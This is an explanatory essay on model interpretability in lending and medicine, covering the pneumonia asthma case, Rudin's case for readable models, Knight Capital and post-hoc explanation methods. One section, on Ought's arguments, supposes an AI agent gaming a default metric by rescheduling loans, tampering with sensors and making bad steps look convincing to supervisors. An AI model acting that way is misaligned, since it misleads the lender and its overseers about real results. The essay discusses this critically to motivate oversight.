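The neural networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and the team knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. The networks might also have learned that pregnancy was protective, for example, because pregnant women got aggressive treatment too. The team instead used logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in a single weight that anybody could change.

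Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They fitted a generalized additive model, which gives each input a curve showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds up these effects. They also included ten pairs of inputs, whose effects a reader can view as heat maps. The model showed the asthma pattern again, as well as two patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

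A hospital can repair such a model by deleting the asthma curve, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero across the patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average prediction. Redrawing the curve well is harder, because the records contain little evidence of how asthmatics fare without intensive care, and somebody has to guess how high the new curve should go. Wheezing is also an input, and it may carry some of the same information as asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that if engineers remove an input and retrain the model, the curves of related inputs will change.

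The case is good evidence that reading a model can expose a dangerous error, but weaker evidence that a business must deploy a readable model, because the 1990s team found the error in one model and used that finding to judge another. The lender could also keep running its 600 trees and train a readable model on the same loans to look for suspicious patterns. It would find faults in the data, but it could miss faults that only the trees have. And since no hospital used the neural networks, nobody knows whether they would have harmed more patients than the less accurate regression did.

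### Rules that are strange but may be right

The asthma rule was easy to catch because everyone knows that asthma is bad for the lungs. Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, which people can't follow even with full access, from nonintuitive ones, which people can follow but can't make sense of. Making a model readable solves only the first problem. They suggest that if the hospital's model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor would have had no good reason to delete that input or to trust it.

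Selbst and Barocas mention a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved thought this showed that these employees were informed consumers who made active choices. He or she may be right, but people can make up a story like that for almost any finding. In another well-known example, researchers discovered that an image model was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas both remembered this example while writing their article, but they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up.

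A lender that reads its model therefore needs a policy for rules that nobody can explain. It will keep some flukes if it accepts every rule that isn't obviously wrong, but it will lose many of the patterns that made machine learning worth using if it drops every rule without a convincing explanation. Selbst and Barocas recommend that businesses also document how they built the model, including the goals they chose and the options they rejected. A lender's records could show, for example, whether it aimed to minimise defaults or maximise profit, which may not be obvious even from a very readable table.

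### Whether people notice the mistakes in front of them

Most people who use a model look at it while dealing with a case, as a loan officer would, rather than to search it for faults. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether seeing inside a model helps such people.

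Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment. Both versions gave the same rounded prices for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the formula, not from how accurate it was.

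People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict, which supports the claim that a readable procedure helps people work out new cases. But they followed the formula's predictions no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-fact black box, even though they would have done better to follow them.

The most revealing test was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it added $700,000 to this apartment's price for two extra bathrooms that few buyers would want. People who were shown the weights could have seen the problem from them, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who weren't.

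| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Who corrected the three-bathroom price more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Nothing: this was the original design | People who couldn't see the weights |
| 2 | 750 | Cut prices to a tenth, closer to the US norm | People who couldn't see the weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before showing them the model | No detectable difference |
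| 4 | 800 | Warned half the people that the apartment was unusual | Without the warning, people who couldn't see the weights; with it, no detectable difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people too much to look at, so people failed to notice when an apartment was unusual. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, and so does the third experiment, where people had already studied each apartment for themselves. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were also the worst at predicting the formula's estimates and at pricing ordinary apartments, though the researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data.

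The participants were online workers who earned between $1 and $2.50, and experienced loan officers may do better. The experiments also tested only one kind of model. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that staff will catch a model's errors just because they can see its weights.

They don't undermine the pneumonia case, however. The researchers read the formula, saw the large weight on bathrooms and invented an apartment that the formula would misprice. People can find errors in a readable model when they look for them, but often miss them when they are busy with something else. So the lender should give its risk team time to study the table, and perhaps have loan officers write down their own view of an application before they see its score. Warnings about unusual applications might help too, but the lender would have to work out which applications were unusual, whereas the researchers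 already knew which apartments were.

Seeing the weights may also matter less to staff than being able to overrule the result. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them, even slightly. A business may need that willingness, but letting staff adjust forecasts can make the forecasts less accurate. People in the apartment experiments had the final say on every price, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that on ordinary apartments they did worse than if they had copied the formula.

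### When results come late or can be gamed

A lender can compare its loan officers' judgement with what borrowers later did, but a firm that makes three acquisitions a year would need about sixty years to learn whether its AI adviser gives good advice. Ought's argument for judging the process starts from decisions like these acquisitions, whose outcomes accumulate too slowly to judge the adviser by.

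Ought says that collecting outcomes is expensive or impossible for long-range forecasting, government policy and institutional planning. Developers who train only on outcomes will therefore get AI that is good at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, and poor at more important decisions where feedback is slow. To avoid this, Ought wants developers to break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate and check each one.

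Ought gives the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. They can't wait decades to find out, but they can search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on people like them, throw out those with a high risk of bias and combine the rest. Similarly, the firm buying companies can check this week whether its adviser read the target's leases, compared its sales with those of similar firms and asked why the owner is selling.

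Ought's second reason applies even when results arrive quickly. Any measure of results only approximates what people want, and a system trained hard enough on the measure will exploit the difference. Suppose the lender counts a default when a borrower falls 90 days behind within the first year, and rewards an agent for keeping defaults down. If the agent can reschedule payments, it may move every struggling borrower's due dates into the second year. Recorded defaults fall, but the lender still loses the money. Ought expects more capable systems to exploit measures in much more harmful ways, tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions wherever that is the easier way to get a good score. If people instead understand each component's role and have reasons to think it will fill that role, training doesn't push the component to raise the overall score by whatever means it can find.

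But people can also misjudge steps, as surgeons did with radical mastectomy. A system that learns to take steps its supervisors approve of may also learn to make bad steps look convincing. Bad steps are harder to disguise when each step is short, but someone still has to judge whether the steps together lead to a good decision.

Ought also concedes that training on outcomes has usually worked better. In vision and language, engineers began with structured systems, then replaced them with systems trained end to end because those performed much better. A business with plentiful outcomes should therefore hesitate to give up end-to-end training. The acquisitions firm has too few outcomes to train on, so it gives up little by judging the process. For the lender, which has 20,000 outcomes a year, the danger of gaming is the more serious consideration, especially if its AI does more than score applications.

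### Who answers for the decision

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) sets out the approach of Leahy and Alfour's company, Conjecture, which wants people to build AI the way they build software. They think businesses want AI to do the kind of work a manager could describe on a sheet of paper for an intern. In their view, developers should therefore write, test and maintain such instructions as carefully as good engineers do code. Developers instead "grow" a neural network from a huge pile of data and hope that it does the work.

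Leahy and Alfour illustrate the problem with an anonymous programmer's story about the Oracle Database. The code ran to millions of lines, with thousands of settings that interacted in ways nobody had written down. After changing one line, programmers had to run millions of tests, which took days, and then patch whatever had broken. Leahy and Alfour think AI developers are worse off, because Oracle's programmers could at least test small parts of the code separately. A developer who retrains a network to fix one failure may cause another without being able to predict where.

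Leahy and Alfour point out that developers can make a neural network more capable by adding data, without understanding it any better. People normally infer from a better product, such as a faster aircraft, that its maker understands it better, but this inference fails for AI. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that the supplier of the most accurate score can explain how it works.

Leahy and Alfour argue that it is easier to hold people responsible for systems that can be inspected. If Facebook's engineers had written its recommendation system by hand, and one of them had added a line cutting the popularity of an ethnic minority's posts by 10%, a court could find the line, identify who wrote and approved it, and clear everybody else. If a trained network had the same effect, the company could blame "The Algorithm", and no particular person would have made the decision. Complexity protects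 people in large bureaucracies from blame in much the same way. Simple systems give people a reason to be careful, because they know that others can trace a mistake to them. Leahy and Alfour quote an IBM presentation from 1979: "A computer can never be held accountable." IBM concluded that computers should therefore never make management decisions.

That conclusion goes too far. The credit committee can answer for rejecting an applicant who scores 49 points on the twelve-line table, even if a computer applies the table. To do so, the committee needs a reasonable idea of what the table will do, and it has much less idea of what the 600 trees will do. A law or a contract can make the lender compensate victims of the trees' mistakes whether or not anyone understands them. But complexity makes it harder to establish who was careless, and Leahy and Alfour hope the prospect of being found out will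 keep people honest.

The Oracle story also weakens part of their case. Human programmers wrote every line of that database, and they still couldn't tell what a change would do. Building AI as software would help only if its builders also kept the software simple.

### What the lender owes the applicant

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Sarah Bax, a math teacher, asked how officials could justify using a measure they couldn't explain to judge people. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that people like Bax have a moral right to an explanation.

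For Vredenburgh, a right has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and protect it better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to have a say in the rules that govern them, adjust their behaviour to those rules, and get mistakes put right. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. She includes private institutions that hand out things people need, such as credit.

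She thinks people need two kinds of explanation. To adjust her behaviour, the applicant with 49 points needs to know what the lender rewards and what tends to make people repay. To challenge the rule itself, she also needs to know why the lender set the threshold for debt payments at 20% of income. Selbst and Barocas similarly object that explanations that only tell people how to do better next time take the rules for granted and shift responsibility for a bad result from the system's designers to the rejected applicant.

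Vredenburgh argues that people need more than evidence that something went wrong, even if such evidence is easier to provide. One example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. But most people who heard that they had scored "red" wouldn't know what the test was for or whether it was a fair way to choose employees.

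Her Australian example shows that a general description of a procedure can be enough for people to contest its results. The government looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when they rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without knowing anything else about how the government had handled their files. But the method still produced many false debts, even though it was a single division that any official could have checked. The example supports the claim that people can contest a procedure they understand, but it is also evidence against expecting someone to spot the errors in a simple procedure before it does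 harm.

To limit the burden of explanation, Vredenburgh would let a lender keep using a complex model as long as the lender described the general rules truthfully and gave applicants free access to experts who could help them. She would rule out an opaque procedure only where the stakes are high, the decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, and people have no chance to learn how to meet the rules. Since she treats credit as an entitlement, whether a lender may use the 600 trees depends on whether any simple description of them is true. If the lender tells an applicant to reduce her debts and she is refused again after doing so, the explanation has only wasted her time and money.

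*No right to an explanation*, a reply to this line of argument, argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh herself accepts that the duty to explain varies with circumstances. If applicants can go to a dozen lenders that use different models, a detailed explanation from any one of them matters less.

### Knight Capital

The argument so far assumes that people who can inspect a procedure will understand it. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, is the hardest case for that assumption. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes through ordinary software that its own staff could read. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates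 American markets, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The firm had written new code to join a New York Stock Exchange program. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the signal that activated the new code on the other servers activated the old function on this one. According to Feldman's brief of the same case, the old code had once contained a feature that made the server stop when it had filled a customer's order. Programmers had since moved that feature and never retested the code.

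So the server didn't stop, and Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Its systems had emailed staff 97 error messages before trading opened that morning, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

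A programmer who read the old function carefully could have seen that nothing would stop it. But nobody had a reason to read code that the firm no longer used, and reading the new code alone would not have revealed the danger. The fault came from the combination of new code, old code and one neglected server. Knight's software was inspectable in the sense that anyone with access could read any line, but understanding it also required knowing how the parts worked together, and nobody knew that on the morning of the failure. With 5,000 interacting rules, the lender would likewise be able to read every rule without knowing how they worked together. It probably wouldn't have that problem with its twelve-line table.

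The most useful safeguard for Knight would have been a control that halts a system when it behaves abnormally, which WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists among the controls at issue. A program that compared the number of shares customers had ordered with the number Knight was trading could have stopped the losses early. This check would not have required anyone to read the trading system's code, so it would have worked just as well on a neural network.

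Readable code did help afterwards. Investigators traced the loss to a particular server and a feature that programmers had moved years before, and Knight's programmers could have removed the old function without changing anything else. If a neural network had sent the orders, investigators might not have been able to find out why it sent too many.

Asking loan officers to reproduce a model's scores is a way to test whether they understand the model as it stands. Before changing a procedure, a business can also ask people who didn't design the change to predict how it will affect a sample of cases. Knight's staff unintentionally took this kind of test when they removed the new code, expecting the orders to stop.

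## Does a readable model cost accuracy?

The lender's £1.2 million loss may only mean that its points table is poor. Rudin thinks people assume too quickly that accuracy requires a black box. She has worked on prediction in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and says she has not yet found a high-stakes decision that needed a black box.

She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, but she limits this claim mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns make sense to people in the field. Missed payments and debt ratios qualify, but the pixels of a photograph don't. She writes that with properly prepared structured data, there is "often no significant difference in performance" between complex models, such as boosted trees and neural networks, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression and rule lists.

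She also thinks reading a model can make the next one more accurate. She helped predict failures in New York City's power grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find problems in the data, then fixing those problems. Most published comparisons use fixed datasets, so they leave out this advantage.

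Rudin makes two proposals that put the burden of proof on whoever wants a black box. Under the stronger one, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. It is hard to see a good objection to the weaker proposal, which would take most lenders a few weeks of an analyst's time. The stronger one requires somebody to decide what "equally well" means, and many of the accuracy gaps below are small enough to argue about.

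### How an algorithm finds a readable model

An algorithm can fit a rule list by searching for the one that minimises

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that cuts errors by at least one percentage point. It can fit a points table in much the same way, by searching for whole-number points and charging for every line it uses.

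These searches are difficult because there are so many possible tables, about 7 quadrillion if each of twelve lines can be worth any whole number of points from −10 to 10. Analysts used to fit a logistic regression and round off its weights, but Rudin says the resulting tables tend not to be accurate. Newer algorithms use mathematical shortcuts to rule out most candidates without testing them. One of them, CORELS, took under a minute to find the three-rule list for predicting arrests. On data from Broward County, Florida, that list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which is far longer.

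People read a rule list from the top and stop at the first rule that fits. Krishnamoorthy (2026) points out in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* that each rule therefore applies only to cases that matched none of the rules above it, which makes a long list harder to follow than it looks.

An additive model, the kind that exposed the asthma pattern, has one curve for each input and adds up the curves' heights. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built one for home-equity loans. One input is an outside risk rating, where higher is safer. The model adds 0.782 to an applicant's risk score if the rating is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. It then subtracts 1.094 from the score of every applicant who has a rating. A rating of 33 is below all four thresholds, so it contributes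 1.799 to the score, while a rating of 78 is below only the last and contributes −0.326. The training process could not make any of the four added amounts negative, so a better rating never raises the predicted risk.

Additive models can miss patterns that depend on several inputs at once. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that boosted trees can let the effect of utilization, the share of a credit limit that someone is using, vary with payment history and the age of the credit file. High utilization may mean little for a person who has paid on time for ten years and a lot for one who missed a payment last month. An additive model gives utilization the same effect for both people unless its builder includes a term that combines utilization with payment history. Combinations of three or more inputs are much harder to display than pairs.

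### Why many models do about equally well

Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect. He used it to criticize statisticians who treated their one model as a picture of nature. Rudin uses the same effect to dispute Breiman's view that accurate models have to be complex. She argues that if a dataset allows a large and varied set of good models, some of them are probably readable.

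The effect comes largely from noise, the part of an outcome that the inputs can't predict. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives the example that whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they find a new job. Loan defaults are similarly hard to predict. Suppose the 600 trees give each of 1,000 similar applicants a 6.1% chance of default, and a simpler model gives each a 5.5% chance. The trees predict 61 defaults and the simpler model predicts 55. But the number of defaults in a group this size typically varies by seven or eight by chance alone, so a lender can't tell from its records which model is right.

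*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why simple models can perform well on noisy data. A flexible model easily fits accidents in noisy training records, so it does worse on new cases. The analyst responds by restricting the search to simpler models. A larger share of these perform nearly as well as the best one, and they are varied enough that some even simpler model probably matches one of them.

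*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a version of this under stated assumptions. The argument doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular lender, and the easiest way to find out is probably to fit several and test them. Equally accurate models can also disagree about the same person, so the woman who scored 49 might get her loan under one good table and not under another. Rudin sees this variety as a chance for experts to pick the model that makes most sense to them, though an applicant might see the result as luck.

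### The FICO challenge

In 2018, the American credit-scoring company FICO gave researchers about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines. The data included 23 facts about each applicant and whether they had fallen 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. She and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which sorts the facts into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, calculates a risk for each group and combines the ten risks.

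Chen and colleagues later compared this model with others on both the raw data and a version that sorted each value into a band, as in the risk rating above.

| Model | AUC, raw inputs | AUC, prepared inputs | Accuracy, prepared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with ten groups | – | 0.806 | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 | 73.1% |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.782 | 0.800 | 73.2% |
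| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 | 73.1% |

The differences between models on prepared data are well within the variation between test rounds. Preparing the data helped every model in the table more than switching models would have. A lender that compared logistic regression with XGBoost on the raw data would have seen an advantage for the black box, but preparing the data would have removed that advantage.

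These data suited readable models, though. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes the original entry, says most algorithms perform about the same when every input is interpretable, as all 23 were here. About half of these borrowers defaulted, far more than at most lenders. The outside risk rating also summarizes other risk markers, and the additive model shows how many points a rating earns but not how the rating was calculated.

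The team won an award for its entry. FICO said the winning teams had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable", which is almost the opposite of Rudin's conclusion.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some people still believe in a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) include a chart of interpretability against performance in *Transparent AI*, although they suggest rule-based models for financial risk scoring.

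On some credit data, readable models are clearly less accurate. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, tested models on credit card defaults in Taiwan. Logistic regression had an AUC of about 0.719, against 0.775 for XGBoost. They had sorted the inputs into bands for the logistic regression, so poor preparation is a less likely explanation here than it would be for the raw FICO data. On data from four East African countries the gap was about 0.019, but those models predicted who had a bank account, not who would repay. Kanziga and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of 41 methods, in which combinations of many models consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC.

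Their own solution adds a boosted-tree correction to a logistic regression. It matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, but only 6.3% of its predictions there came almost entirely from the readable regression. On the East African data, people with no more than primary education were 32 percentage points more likely than others to get a prediction that relied heavily on the correction.

A lender that finds a gap like this should try more accurate readable models before giving up on readability. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) recommends the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model fitted by boosting, and a logistic regression that uses the results of very small decision trees as inputs.

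Krishnamoorthy included the EBM in a test on twelve mostly medical datasets. He also counted the conditions a reviewer would have to read to check each model. His own method builds small trees but lets each input appear in only one of them.

| Model | Mean AUC | Conditions in the whole model, mean | Conditions in the whole model, median | Conditions per prediction, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthy's trees | 0.830 | 72 | 37 | 30 |
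| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 | 514 | 29 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 | 1,034 | 279 |

The EBM was the most accurate on average, ahead of the black boxes. But on a dataset with 178 inputs, checking all the EBM's curves would require a reviewer to read about 145,000 conditions. A loan officer could use such a model to explain one refusal, but a risk committee could not realistically read all of it. Krishnamoorthy's trees were short enough to read in full and slightly less accurate than XGBoost on eleven of the twelve datasets. Eleven of the datasets have fewer than 600 cases, whereas a lender with 200,000 loans gives a complex model far more data to learn from.

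*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of an additive model with pairwise terms, on 300 datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into classes. But it considers every pair of inputs, so on the FICO data it could have 23 curves and 253 heat maps.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested how models perform on cases unlike any in their training data, which a lender may face when it enters a new market. They removed a whole region of each dataset, trained the models on the rest and tested them on the removed region. On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees. However, two datasets account for more than half of its average advantage, and the tests did not change the relationship between inputs and outcomes, as a recession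 could. Still, the result gives a lender some reason to expect a smoother model to predict more accurately for unfamiliar applicants.

Opaque models are improving as well. In 2025, Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a broad benchmark on which one such network, TabPFN-2.5, substantially outperformed carefully tuned tree models. This result suggests that "can't" is too strong, but the benchmark ranks methods across many datasets, so it doesn't show how much a lender would gain.

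Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) made networks of this type partly readable in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*. They replaced the last layer so that each prediction is a visible weighted average of past outcomes, and performance on 55 datasets stayed on par. A lender could then see which past borrowers a prediction relied on, but not why the rest of the network treated them as similar to the applicant.

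### Where readable rules lose accuracy

An average accuracy gap can hide that readable rules do well on most cases and badly on a few. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American organisations recovered from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a patient, partly because they deteriorated while staff looked for a match. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) tried to identify hard-to-place kidneys early, so that staff could offer them outside the normal waiting-list order.

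The models estimate the chance that a patient will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. There are two sets of readable rules, one from a single decision tree and one extracted from a random forest. Each set recommends an action only if the plausible range for that chance lies entirely above or entirely below two-thirds. If neither set recommends an action, or the two disagree, the case goes to XGBoost, which stands in for a human reviewer.

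| Which rules made a recommendation | Share of 21,574 test kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets, in agreement | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the decision tree | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the forest's rules | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither set, or the two in conflict | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

Where both sets of rules agreed, they almost matched XGBoost. Over all the kidneys, weighted error was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost alone, with missing a hard-to-place kidney counted as twice as bad as bypassing the queue needlessly. About two-thirds of the increase came from kidneys on which only one set made a recommendation. Staff would know which kidneys those were before making any offers, so they could send them to XGBoost too. That would bring overall accuracy within about 0.3 percentage points of XGBoost's, but a black box would then decide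 about a fifth of the cases.

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with past decisions, in which doctors may have turned down good kidneys. Because the rules were readable, Pollack and colleagues were able to use an AI agent to compare 113 of them with medical research. The agent suggested reversing eight, six of which concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better than doctors had assumed. Clinicians still need to check these suggestions. If the suggestions are right, a model that predicts past decisions more accurately will also repeat more of the doctors' mistakes.

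### Text, images and plans

Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language, and thinks this is because such problems contain little noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so a more complex model can keep finding real patterns where a lending model would start fitting chance differences in who repays.

She hopes to make some image models interpretable anyway. One design identifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of training pictures. It has been about as accurate as the ordinary networks it is based on. A person can see which training pictures the model relied on, but a network still computes how similar the parts are, so this design is much less readable than a twelve-line table.

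Bank statements pose a similar problem for the lender. It could add a line to its table that gives 8 points for steady income, but somebody first has to read the statements and judge whether the income is steady. If a language model does that, people can still read the table, but they can't inspect the judgement behind that line.

Open-ended planning is harder still, because a firm deciding how to enter a new market has no fixed list of inputs and no column of correct answers for an algorithm to fit a table to. Nobody has a readable model that can draft such a plan as well as a language model can. Generative AI already makes up more than half of the systems that UK financial firms report, so Rudin's claim probably covers a shrinking share of what businesses do with AI.

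But some of that shift is avoidable. A lender that has 23 clean columns of data and asks a language model for a default probability is using an opaque method where a readable one might do just as well. Rudin's weaker proposal, which would require the lender to report how a readable model performs, would be useful here.

### What a small loss of accuracy costs the lender

As an illustration, suppose one branch of the lender's business makes 10,000 loans a year. The default rate is 4.0% with the best opaque model and 4.2% with the best readable one. The readable model therefore leads to 20 extra defaults a year. At £6,000 each, they cost the lender £120,000.

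In return, staff have a better chance of finding a hidden fault, such as a pattern like the asthma rule. If a fault would cost £1.2 million, readability pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than

£120,000 ÷ £1,200,000 = 10 percentage points.

Lowering the chance from 15% to 3% would save £144,000 a year on average, which is enough. Lowering it from 15% to 8% would save £84,000, which isn't. The answer depends heavily on the accuracy gap:

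| Extra defaults with the readable model | Yearly cost | Reduction in the chance of a fault needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | Any reduction pays |
| 0.2% of loans | £120,000 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.5% of loans | £300,000 | 25 percentage points |
| 1% of loans | £600,000 | 50 percentage points |

If the gap is one percentage point, as in the lender's original comparison, preventing faults alone will rarely justify a readable model. If building and maintaining the readable model also costs £60,000 a year in analysts' time, the break-even point for a gap of 0.2 points rises from 10 to 15 percentage points.

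The lender can find the cost of a default in its accounts, but the other figures are harder to know. By the same formula as before, a random trial would need about 154,000 loans in each group to tell a 4.0% default rate from a 4.2% one, which is about thirty years of lending. The lender could get an answer sooner from old applications, but only about people it approved.

The chance of a hidden fault is even harder to estimate, because the lender can't count faults it has never found. It also can't be sure that a readable model would reduce that chance by much, since people often overlook errors in models they can read.

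The cost of a fault depends on how long it lasts. A fault that raised defaults from 4% to 6% would cost £1.2 million over a full year, but the lender would see the extra defaults in its repayment records and could stop it sooner. A fault that made the model refuse good applicants would not show up in those records. It could continue for years, and reading the model might be the cheapest way to find it.

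## Explaining a scoring model after the fact

A lender can't make sense of its model's 600 decision trees by reading them, but it can run the model as often as it likes. Post-hoc methods therefore run the model on altered applications, record how the output changes and turn the results into reasons for the score. Durán and Jongsma doubted that staff have grounds to trust a second program that explains the first. Whether staff do depends on what the second program calculates.

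Suppose a man earns £24,000 and owes £15,000, and the trees put his chance of default at 17%. The lender breaks even at 11.8%, so it refuses him and wants to tell him why. To keep the arithmetic short, assume income and debt are the model's only inputs.

### Three ways to produce a reason

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one application. The software makes perhaps a thousand copies of the application and adds random noise to the income and debt in each. It runs the model on every copy, then looks for the linear formula *g* that minimises

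Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for an altered copy x′, and π(x′) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs the formula g uses. For this applicant, the formula might add 0.6 percentage points of risk for each extra £1,000 of debt and subtract 0.4 points for each extra £1,000 of income.

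SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides the gap between the applicant's prediction and an average prediction among the inputs. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory for sharing a team's winnings. Imagine that the members join one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and average this over every possible order. With a model, the lender learns the inputs one at a time instead. Input *j* receives

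φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (J − |S| − 1)! ÷ J! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

where J is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *j*, and v(S) is the prediction when the lender knows only the inputs in S. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*.

Suppose predicted default is 5% with nothing known, 7% with income known, 11% with debt known and 17% with both.

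| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 7 − 5 = 2 | 17 − 7 = 10 |
| Debt, then income | 17 − 11 = 6 | 11 − 5 = 6 |
| Average | 4 | 8 |

Income receives 4 points and debt 8, which together account for the rise from 5% to 17%.

These two numbers don't show that income and debt interact in the model. On its own, income adds 2 points and debt adds 6. Another 4 points appear only when the model has both facts, and SHAP gives half of them to each input. A model that predicted 5%, 9%, 13% and 17% in the same four situations would have no such interaction, yet its SHAP values would also be 4 and 8. Even a lender that knew about the interaction wouldn't know its cause. People with low incomes may struggle more with large debts, or the trees may have fitted a chance pattern in the records.

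The applicant can't tell what to do either. The 8 points for debt compare the model's output when his debt is known with its output when it isn't, which in practice is an average over other applicants' debts. They don't show what would happen if he owed £14,000, or how much he would have to repay to get below 11.8%.

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision, such as "With £4,000 less debt you would have been approved." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions and described finding one as a search for the smallest change that produces the desired result. An analyst decides which inputs may change and how to compare, say, £1,000 of debt with £1,000 of income. A program then tries altered applications, preferring small changes, until it finds one the model would approve.

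Suppose the trees' estimate falls to 11.5% once the applicant repays £4,000 and his debt drops to £11,000. The lender can confirm this by running the changed application. LIME's formula would have given 14.6%, because it lowers the estimate by only 0.6 points for each £1,000 repaid. The trees' output changes in jumps, which a straight line can't reproduce.

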